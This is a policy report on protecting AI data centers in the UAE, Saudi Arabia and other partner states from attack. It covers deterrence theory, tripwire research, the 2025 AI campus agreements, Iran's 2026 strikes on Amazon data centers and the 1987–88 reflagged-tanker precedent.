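# Protecting AI data centers in the Gulf and other partner states against attack

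## What is being protected, and what a promise of protection consists of

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Since 2025, American firms and their partners have planned to build some of the biggest ones outside the United States, including several in Persian Gulf states. Only some of the states that host them have a defense treaty with the United States. If someone attacks a data center full of American chips in Abu Dhabi, who has committed to respond?

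If a data center in the United Arab Emirates were attacked, the UAE would be defending its own soil. The American company that owns the chips would lose property but could not strike back. The United States has the means to do so, but its obligation is much less clear. Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, during its war with the United States and Israel, now provide some evidence on the question.

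### What is in the building

"Compute" usually means chips together with the buildings, power and cooling needed to run them. Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin compared it with oil in *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, an article for the Washington think tank CSIS written while war with Iran was still looming. Both commodities require enormous upfront investment, are subject to export controls, and supply civilian economies and armed forces. But compute has no single point of capture comparable to an oil field. It depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and a shortage of any of them stops the rest. An attacker can therefore disable a data center by hitting its electrical substation, cooling plant or cables instead of the hall that houses the chips.

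The Gulf attracts data centers mostly because of its energy. Data centers accounted for 4.4 percent of US power demand in 2023, and CSIS cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028, while US permits and grid connections lag behind. Saudi Arabia and the UAE offer cheap power, lighter regulation and a location from which to serve the Middle East and Africa.

The harm from an attack on a data center depends on what its chips are doing. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data, often over weeks or months, with thousands of chips working in lockstep. An attack on a training site mainly delays the work. Engineers save the state of a training run at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy if it survives and they can find another cluster of similar size, which they may not. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference.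 An attack on a site that does this immediately interrupts service for everyone who depends on it, until the operator moves the traffic elsewhere. Each request is small, and any data center with a copy of the model and spare chips can handle it.

Cloud providers such as Amazon group their data centers by area into regions. Each region contains several availability zones with separate power supplies, so a customer who spreads work across two or three zones can keep running if one fails. This protects well against fires, floods and power cuts, which seldom hit two zones on the same day, but poorly against war, because an attacker with enough missiles can aim at every zone in the region. The customer then needs a copy in another region, perhaps in another country, whose laws may not allow the data in.

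### Punishment, denial and the attacker's arithmetic

Deterrence means persuading somebody not to attack. The usual division into two kinds goes back to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, and it works only if the attacker believes the threat. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail or to achieve little, for example with interceptors, a thicker roof or a spare site a thousand miles away. Denial affects even an attacker who believes nothing the defender says, because the interceptors are there with or without a promise.

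Threats are hardest to make credible when they are made on behalf of someone else, a practice strategists call extended deterrence. NATO faced this problem throughout the Cold War. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* describes how the alliance had to secure American protection for Europe and then make American punishment credible to Moscow. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling took the national border as a rough guide to which threats others will believe. He argued that a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if nobody states it, while a threat to fight for anything abroad needs work before others take it seriously. He called this a very tentative approximation, but it fits Abu Dhabi well. Iran can easily believe that the UAE would want to answer an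 attack on its own territory, but it can also see that the Emiratis could do it only limited harm. The United States could do Iran enormous harm, but would have to convince Tehran that it would do so over a data center in another country.

States try to create that belief in several ways. One is to set a red line, an act that the state says or clearly implies it will answer with serious harm to the attacker. Another is to sign a treaty, though even a treaty leaves room for argument. Reiter and Poast point out in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its postwar alliances. Some cover only certain areas, and some let each member decide how much help is appropriate. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 despite having a treaty with it.

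The attacker's side of the matter fits into one line. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will hold back when

p × G < r × C

where p is the chance that the attack gets through, G is what the attacker gains if it does, r is the chance of retaliation that the attacker would not otherwise suffer, and C is the cost of that retaliation. Denial lowers p or G, and punishment raises r or C.

Suppose the chance of a successful attack is p = 0.5, the attacker's gain from success is G = 10, the chance of punishment is r = 0.1 and the loss from punishment is C = 40, with G and C in the same arbitrary units. The attacker expects to gain 5 and lose 4, so it attacks, even though the punishment is four times as large as the prize. Raising r to 0.2 increases the expected loss to 8, which deters the attack. Better air defenses that cut p to 0.3 also deter it, because the expected gain falls to 3.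 With the other values unchanged, the expected gain and loss are equal when r is 0.125, p is 0.4 or G is 8. Moving customers' work quickly to another country counts as a form of defense because it lowers G.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimates of these numbers. A protector (a state that promises, or that others expect, to defend another) may be fully determined to respond and still fail to deter an attacker that puts the chance of a response at 0.1 when it is really 0.9. The inequality also leaves out the harm an attacker expects if it does nothing. A government that thinks it will lose a war by waiting may attack even when the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 8.

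The term r is awkward because it measures only the *extra* chance of retaliation. It is the chance that the attacker suffers the blow if it attacks the data center, minus the chance that it suffers the same blow anyway. In peacetime these might be 0.25 and 0.05, which gives r = 0.2 and an expected loss of 8. If the protector is already bombing the attacker, the chance of a further heavy blow might be 0.95 if the attacker hits the data center and 0.9 if it does not. Although retaliation is now almost certain, r has dropped to 0.05 and the expected loss to 2, so the attack goes ahead. To stop it by punishment alone, the protector would have to raise C above 100, compared with 25 in peacetime. To stop it by denial alone, the protector would have to reduce p below 0.2.

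Schelling makes the same point without the arithmetic in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book. He argues that pain influences an opponent only if it appears to depend on what the opponent does, so every threat needs a matching assurance that good behavior will not be punished. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars have only recently begun to study such assurances properly. In the middle of a war, assurances are harder to supply than threats. A protector can recover some of r by holding back, for example, a class of target that it has so far spared and would strike only in response to an attack on data centers. The attacker then has something left to lose, as long as it believes that the protector would otherwise keep sparing those targets.

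### Whether tripwires work

A tripwire is another attempt to raise r. The protector places people or property where an attack would hit them, in the hope that their loss will draw it into the fight. The standard example is the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do against the Red Army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Snyder thought the purpose of such a force was to implicate the nuclear powers through "something stronger than a treaty contract". A campus full of American chips can look like a tripwire, so it matters whether the classic version, which uses soldiers, works as its advocates expect.

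Reiter and Poast argue that small troop deployments mostly do not deter attacks. They doubt that soldiers' deaths force a leader to fight. After the attacks on American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider war, and the United States eventually withdrew. In the autumn of 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. An attacker that expects the protector to intervene may also go ahead anyway if it can win before help arrives and then hold a stronger position, which strategists call a fait accompli. Reiter and Poast conclude that troops deter when there are enough of them to change the local balance of power, or at least to slow the attacker down.

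Reiter and Poast's best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, alongside 60,000 South Korean troops, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, after Kim had assured him that it would be over in days, and told Kim that the Americans should not have time to come to their senses. Another explanation for the change is a January 1950 speech in which the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin still worried about American intervention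 after it. The comparison is useful because the place and the people stay the same while the number of troops changes, but between Stalin's two answers the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China. The United States did go to war for South Korea in 1950, but its willingness to fight had not deterred an attacker who expected to win before it could intervene.

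The other large case in *The Truth About Tripwires* is weaker because it is a counterfactual. Germany's war plan in 1914 required a very fast march through Belgium. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders; it had 25,000, and fell two days behind the German schedule. German generals already assumed that Britain would intervene, but too late to matter. Reiter and Poast argue that a token British force in Belgium would therefore not have changed German expectations, whereas a substantial one would have wrecked the timetable and might have prevented the war, though nobody can check that last claim. On Berlin, they can cite archives opened since Schelling wrote, which indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade the western half of the city. If so, the garrison was not what prevented an invasion.

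The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward directly tested the public-opinion part of the theory in an experiment described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people online, each of whom read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including the number of American troops already in the victim's territory, and estimated how much each feature changed support for American intervention.

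| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops present | No US troops | about +3 |
| A few thousand US troops present | No US troops | about +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | No approval | about +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | about −6 |
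| Success unlikely | Almost certain success | about −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

Troops changed respondents' opinions only slightly, and a few thousand had as much effect as tens of thousands. Tripwire theory would predict the equal effect, but its small size counts against the theory. Respondents cared far more about whether the United States would win and how many Americans would die.

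In these scenarios the attacker had not fired on the Americans, which is a serious gap because a tripwire is supposed to work through an attack on the troops. Musgrave and Ward then ran two experiments with hypothetical attacks of that kind, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). They found that such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, more from a wish for revenge than from concern for America's reputation. In a later paper, *The tripwire effect* (2023), they judged the effect to be at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. Some results point the other way. Michael Tomz, whose work Reiter and Poast cite, found that respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened to act and then backed down if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. All of these findings come from hypothetical situations, and a president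 can go to war without public support.

Polls taken during the 2026 war with Iran measured American opinion in an actual conflict. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the first days of the campaign, 42 percent of Republicans said they would be less likely to support it if American troops in the region were killed or injured, according to The Daily Signal's *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran*. The military announced its first deaths soon after the poll closed. Americans were most likely to rally behind the war in its first two months, but *War with No Rally* (2026), a study of polling from that period, starts from the fact that they did not. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* found that 62 percent opposed a ground invasion. These results count against tripwires, but they are an imperfect test because the United States and Israel had started the war,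 so Americans were judging their own government's decision to fight as well as Iran's response.

Governments may not want tripwires to work, either. Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, argues that none of Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent small forces to Europe to leave the United States no choice but to fight. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the US government saw that soldiers' deaths might drag it into an unwanted war, and it took steps to make such deaths less likely.

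Other scholars are more confident in forces stationed on an ally's territory. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found from data since the Second World War that deterrence held better for American allies when a larger share of American military power was on their own territory, and failed more often when it was only nearby. This is compatible with Reiter and Poast, since forces on an ally's soil both signal commitment and help to fight. Slack, in a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, disagrees outright with Reiter and Poast, arguing that even a small force commits the protector to respond and can deter conventional war. Slack also argues that attackers then turn to methods that do not trigger that response.

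For data centers, that last qualification may matter more than the main finding. Nearly all of this research concerns soldiers who stand in the way of an army that wants to take territory. A data center has a small staff who can go home when the sirens start, and its attacker does not want to occupy it. A drone strike on a cooling plant is over in minutes, may kill nobody, and is a fait accompli that reinforcements cannot reverse. If a few thousand troops add about three points to public support for intervention, there is little reason to expect damaged servers to add more. Reiter and Poast's alternative is forces strong enough to change the outcome on the spot, which for a data center means air defense good enough to bring down p.

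### The course of the 2026 war

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior officials and commanders. Iran retaliated against American bases across the Middle East and, within days, against Amazon's data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* dates the ceasefire between the United States and Iran to 17 June. Before the end of the month, the two sides had exchanged new attacks and agreed to stop them, according to an American official quoted in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The ceasefire collapsed after 7 July, when Iran allegedly attacked three ships in Omani waters in the Strait of Hormuz and the two countries began escalating reprisals. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce,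 same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported another truce in August, again without a lasting agreement. In early November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026) that the two countries were talking through mediators. By 7 December those talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026). The two countries were still exchanging strikes, though at a lower intensity than in the spring. The United States said that it was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*, Rebecca Patterson and Ishaan Thakker described a "low-grade conflict" in its tenth month and quoted "We don't need a deal with Iran" from a post that President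 Trump wrote after the November midterm elections.

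## The 2025 agreements to build AI campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Most plans for very large AI data centers in the Gulf date from President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025. Governments published summaries of the agreements, companies made their own announcements, and reporters obtained some draft terms. These sources describe in detail who may use the chips and how to keep them away from China, but none of them makes anyone responsible for defending the buildings.

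### The Emirati campus

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, the largest outside the United States. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, would build the campus and run it with several American firms, using nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough to get quick answers from a model running there.

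G42 has close ties to the Emirati state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Its shareholders include the ruling family, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). An attack on a G42 building would therefore damage property that the ruling family partly owns.

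A week after the unveiling, OpenAI announced the first phase of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* named G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. The cost is about $30 billion, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. OpenAI's American program, also called Stargate, is separate and would cost up to $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

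Neither government's announcement gave a number of chips. The figure newspapers usually quote comes from two anonymous sources who described a draft to Reuters. It would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would have received 100,000 of them a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would have shared the rest. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated in The National (2025) that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Five years of imports under the draft quota would therefore have been about enough to fill the campus.

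The chips arrived slowly. Middle East Eye reported that Nvidia received an export license only after setbacks over the UAE's ties to China. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of what the draft agreement would have given it in a single year. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the arrival of a first batch in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. By then, Iran had hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE.

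The UAE also had to build or fund data centers in the United States. Under the draft that Reuters described, G42 would build a similar facility there for every one it built at home. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) is looser about who does the work, committing the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. This clause got little attention compared with the chip numbers, but it affects how much destroying the Emirati campus would hurt the United States.

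Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and taken a seat on its board. During Trump's visit, Amazon's cloud division launched a program with the Emirati telecoms company e& and the national cybersecurity council to get more organizations to use public cloud services. The White House expected the program to add $181 billion to the UAE's digital economy by 2033.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

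Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is the state-backed company Humain. During Trump's stop in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia promised to invest in America, a commitment the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The visit also produced deals to buy chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Amazon and Humain announced a $5 billion "AI Zone" the same month.

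The Saudi plans grew in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a Humain data center with AMD and Cisco that would start at 100 megawatts and might reach 1 gigawatt, a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia, and a 2-gigawatt cluster with Luma AI, an American start-up. The three projects would total 3.5 gigawatts if fully built, although many of these figures are ambitions. Humain received the same approval as G42 that month, for up to 35,000 chips.

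### What the two sides meant by security

The word "security" appears often in these documents, usually in connection with China. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, promised that the Emirati agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology". Diversion means that chips, or the use of them, reach someone the United States wants to exclude, as when a smuggler ships the hardware onward or a Chinese company rents time on it from abroad through a front. These guarantees were therefore Emirati promises to the United States about chips, not American promises to keep the UAE safe.

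The main safeguard is control over who uses the campus. The announcement reserved its compute for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments agreed to tighten identity checks on users. The UAE also agreed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones. In June 2025 five people familiar with the project told Reuters that American officials had not yet settled the conditions for exporting the chips or how to enforce the deal. Two of them expected a ban on Chinese technology at the site and limits on employing Chinese nationals, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, which carried the report. Doubters in Washington could point to Huawei's and Alibaba Cloud's continuing business in the UAE, and to a ring that investigators had found smuggling AI chips to China through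 several countries, including the UAE.

G42 had begun to cut its Chinese ties before the 2025 agreements. Under pressure from the Biden administration, it removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments in 2024. Microsoft's investment in G42 came with what the UAE Embassy calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. By February 2026 G42 had also agreed to give American officials a live view of the computing jobs on its clusters and who was running them. The officials call this a "common operating picture", a military term for a shared map of a battle.

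Washington's demands did not change during the war. On 26 March 2026, four weeks into the fighting between Iran and the United States, US and UAE officials met to discuss export controls. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". A working group on export controls would not be expected to discuss air defense, but the two governments were managing the campus's hardware through this one.

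In July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips can be imported without a license by Emirati government agencies and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right until 6 April 2027, after which they must become American companies or apply again to keep it. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms.

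The department's reasons for easing the UAE's access to chips included the country's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. This reverses the exchange that some people hope for, in which a country hosts compute and gets protection in return.

Some in Congress think that the UAE obtained its access to American chips improperly. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, says that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business four days before the 2025 inauguration. It also cites press reports that American intelligence had caught G42 supplying technology that improved Chinese missiles. No investigation has found misconduct in the chip approvals, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, told Congress that the UAE had received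 only what Washington already wanted to export. The suspicion matters for protecting the campus because a president who wanted to fight for it would have to ask some of the same legislators for support.

### Who would defend the sites

No published term of the Emirati or Saudi agreements makes any state or company responsible for defending the data centers against attack. The governments may have agreed privately on their defense, but that would do little to deter Iran unless Iran learned of it.

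Separate documents covered defense on both occasions. During the visit to Abu Dhabi, Lutnick and the Emirati official Khaldoon Al Mubarak signed the AI document, and the two countries also announced a letter of intent on a defense partnership, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists the Saudi AI memorandum under technology and the new Strategic Defense Agreement under regional security, without connecting them. A joint statement on the Saudi AI partnership, published in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, uses the phrase "deepen shared security commitments" to describe the aim of a "long-term, comprehensive economic security partnership", without specifying any attack to which either country would respond.

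The July 2026 export rule comes closest to providing physical protection. It lets the eight American companies bring in security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their data centers, and it lets the Emirati armed forces buy some American military items without individual licenses. Both measures help people there see or stop an attack, but they leave the host state responsible for defending the data centers.

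### Who holds each part of a data center

To treat an attack on the campus as its own concern, a state would need some connection to what was hit. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe two connections that international law recognizes. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its land, and the nationality principle extends that authority to its citizens and companies abroad. For Stargate UAE as the partners announced it, before the strikes led to a redesign, the two principles point to different states.

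| Layer | Who holds it | Which state could claim an interest, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi | The UAE, by territory |
| Building and cooling | G42, which funds and builds the site | The UAE, by territory and by G42's nationality; the United States weakly, through American shareholders |
| Chips | G42 or American companies, depending on who buys them | The United States, through export controls and any American owner; the UAE, by territory |
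| Operation | American companies, in partnership with G42 | The United States, by nationality; the UAE, by territory |
| Workloads (the jobs that customers run) | Customers of approved cloud providers | Each customer's home state, including the UAE where its own agencies are the customers |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The company that developed the model, such as OpenAI | The United States, by nationality, for American models |

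Toward the bottom of the table, the American claims get stronger and the assets get easier to move or copy. A developer that loses one copy of its model weights in a fire has others, so the danger to weights is theft, which the security terms address at length. A missile would destroy the building, the cooling and the chips. An Emirati company owns the building and the cooling, and may own many of the chips. If G42 does sell a majority stake to American firms, the United States would have a much stronger claim to the building as well.

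This mixture of nationalities is common. Richardson and colleagues used public information up to the third quarter of 2024 to identify 775 built or planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of investment value, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Excluding China, companies from the host country operated only 10 percent of projects.

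The researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which made up 36 percent of the total value. Among the rest, the published shares imply that foreign companies ran at least three-fifths of the projects, representing about three-quarters of the value. The true shares could be quite different, because many projects have no reported price and China probably underreports. The data also stop before the 2025 agreements. Saudi Arabia was one of five countries with both American and Chinese operators, so an attack there could damage Chinese business too.

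Richardson and colleagues studied who can regulate these data centers, and their findings bear on defense only indirectly. The nationality principle allows the United States to give Oracle orders about what it does in Abu Dhabi, but does not oblige the United States to shoot down a drone headed for Oracle's servers. A president who had already decided to respond to an attack could cite American ownership as a reason, but another could equally leave the loss to insurers.

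### Digital embassies and Pax Silica

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both proposed "digital embassies", which, according to CSIS, would let a foreign government or company keep its data and systems in the Gulf under its own national laws. A European ministry could, for example, store records in Riyadh without giving Saudi courts authority over them. The protection that the name suggests is legal, and it appeals to customers because they could use cheap Gulf power while remaining under their own laws.

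Treating data centers as "digital embassies" would do little to protect them from missiles. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host country must protect an embassy from intrusion and damage, and the ground under it remains the host's territory. If digital embassies followed the same model, Saudi Arabia would still be responsible for defending a data center in Riyadh. An attack on a site that stores foreign governments' records would give more countries a grievance, which might matter diplomatically, but the proposals as CSIS describes them do not commit any of those countries to fight.

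The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build supply chains for AI, chips, minerals and energy that depend less on China. Qatar joined before the war, and the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration on 14 January 2026. Another nine parties had joined by June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

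In a text of the declaration posted by the Lithuanian government, the signatories do stress cooperation to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* adds that the danger comes from "countries or entities of concern". This is the language of investment screening and spying. It does not cover Iran's attacks in 2026, because blowing up a data center gives the attacker no access to it, influence over it or control of it. Helberg, who designed the initiative, spoke at its June summit, nearly four months after the strikes on Amazon. He described seeing AI's dangers "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", as quoted in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), but that remark did not promise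 to defend anyone.

### The argument over whether hosting compute buys protection

Without a written commitment, the case for protecting the campuses depended on American self-interest. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presented the chip approvals as part of "compute diplomacy", in which the United States uses access to chips to draw partners closer. Mohammed Soliman, a fellow at the institute, had argued in 2025 that Gulf data centers built to American standards would multiply American AI capacity and help it outgrow China's. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises Cisco, said he did not know how to win the AI race without partners with so much capital and energy.

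Shortly before the war, Yacoubian and Zabin of CSIS argued that the United States would come to need the Gulf's data centers and so would probably defend them. They predicted that compute, like oil, would bind Washington to the Gulf "much more tightly than current doctrine acknowledges". The administration's 2025 National Security Strategy had described the Middle East as less important than before, partly because America now exports more oil than it imports. Yacoubian and Zabin thought the data centers would make the region more important again, and they urged officials to prepare for a new security priority there.

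In the same article, Yacoubian and Zabin noted that Iran and its allies had attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in earlier conflicts, and warned that there was no reason to expect them to spare data centers, the power plants that supply them or the undersea cables that connect them. Putting so much in one region made the danger worse. Yacoubian and Zabin did not treat this as an objection to their first argument, and the two are compatible, because the value that would lead the United States to defend the sites also makes them targets for its enemies.

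Hosting more compute makes a country safer only if it makes an American response more likely at least as fast as it makes the target more attractive. In the earlier example, where success was worth 10 to the attacker, an extra chance of retaliation above 0.125 was enough to deter it. If a much bigger campus doubled the gain to 20 and nothing else changed, the extra chance of retaliation would have to exceed 0.25.

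The binding argument may be weak because the United States could fall back on computing capacity at home. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the country already has about 54 percent of the world's computing capacity, and the Emirati agreement requires at least as much new capacity in America as in the UAE. The bigger the Gulf campus gets, the larger the American reserve should be if the campus is lost. By contrast, a large loss of Gulf oil raises the price that American drivers pay within days, while an American company that loses a Gulf data center can move at least some of its customers elsewhere. The binding argument would be stronger if chips or electricity became so scarce that no one had spare capacity.

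The argument also holds only if the United States has had time to become dependent on Gulf data centers, as it did over decades with the region's oil. When the war started in February 2026, the first large batch of chips for the Emirati campus had not yet arrived, so Washington had little to lose there, even if it might have come to need the campus by 2030.

After the strikes, a harsher criticism appeared in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a smaller American military role abroad. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argued that Washington had made investment in these data centers a "loyalty test" for Gulf governments and had then also used the buildings for military purposes. If so, the hosts had taken on more danger than they expected. Destroying a dual-use facility may weaken the enemy's forces as well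 as cause economic damage, and is easier to defend as lawful than destroying a civilian cloud region.

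## Reflagged tankers, 1987–88: when an attack on company property counts as an attack on a state

None of the 2025 agreements settled whether an attack on an American company's building abroad would count as an attack on the United States. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has ruled on the same question for ships. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response to attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf, and Iran sued. The Court held that American ownership of a damaged ship was not enough to make the attack on it an attack on the United States.

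### Kuwait's tankers under the American flag

In 1984, during the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, Iraq began attacking ships in the Gulf, notably tankers carrying Iranian oil. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) recounts how this grew into the "Tanker War", in which missiles, aircraft, warships and mines struck vessels of many countries, including neutral ones. Iran attacked ships trading with Kuwait, and in January 1987 Kuwait asked the Soviet Union and the United States for protection. The United States agreed in March, after it appeared that the Soviet Union would help.

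A ship takes the nationality of the country that registers it, and owners often change registration to save money. The Reagan administration reregistered eleven Kuwaiti tankers as American so that the US Navy could escort them. American Diplomacy's *The Limits of Opposition* (2018) describes this as the first bulk reflagging in American history and its purpose as almost entirely geopolitical. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, and State Department lawyers took care to satisfy that rule, according to Surf Wiki's *Operation Earnest Will*. The tanker Umm al Maradem, for example, became the Sea Isle City. Surf Wiki's *MV Sea Isle City* lists its 1987 owner as Chesapeake Shipping, Inc. and its port of registry as Philadelphia.

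The escorts, called Operation Earnest Will, began on 23 July 1987. The next day the Bridgeton, a reflagged tanker in the first convoy, hit a mine. On 16 October a missile struck the Sea Isle City near a Kuwaiti oil terminal, just after the ship had completed an escorted voyage, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran. Three days later, American destroyers approached Iran's Reshadat oil complex, warned the crew by radio to leave, and wrecked two platforms with gunfire and explosives. The United States told the UN Security Council that Iranian forces had used the complex to track American convoys and support attacks on ships.

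On 14 April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine while returning from an escort mission, and ten sailors were injured. The United States had already told Iran four times that it would not accept minelaying in international or neutral waters, so the red line was fairly clear. On 18 April it launched Operation Praying Mantis, attacking the Salman and Nasr oil complexes and the Iranian navy. Station HYPO's *On April 14, 1988, USS Samuel B. Roberts (FFG-58) Hit a Mine* (2026), which draws on the US Navy's history, lists two "surveillance platforms" destroyed, two ships sunk and a third badly damaged. Iran called the platforms commercial oil installations.

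Reflagging the tankers did not stop the attacks. A mine damaged a tanker in the first convoy, and another damaged a warship after four warnings. If Iran laid them, it may have expected to avoid blame, since both sides in the war were laying mines. In the earlier inequality, a weapon that is hard to trace lowers r, the extra chance of retaliation. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq three months after Praying Mantis, but it had also been losing on land, so it is hard to say how much the American attacks contributed.

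### What the United States had to prove

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The attacked state can respond itself (individual self-defence), and other states can help it (collective self-defence). Any state that uses force in self-defence must report what it has done to the Security Council, as the United States did after both operations.

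Iran brought its case in 1992 under a 1955 treaty with the United States that guaranteed freedom of commerce between their territories. The treaty allowed each side to take measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests", and the United States relied on that exception. The Court ruled that an armed attack could not qualify for the exception if it broke the international law on the use of force, so the Court had to decide whether the Americans had acted in self-defence.

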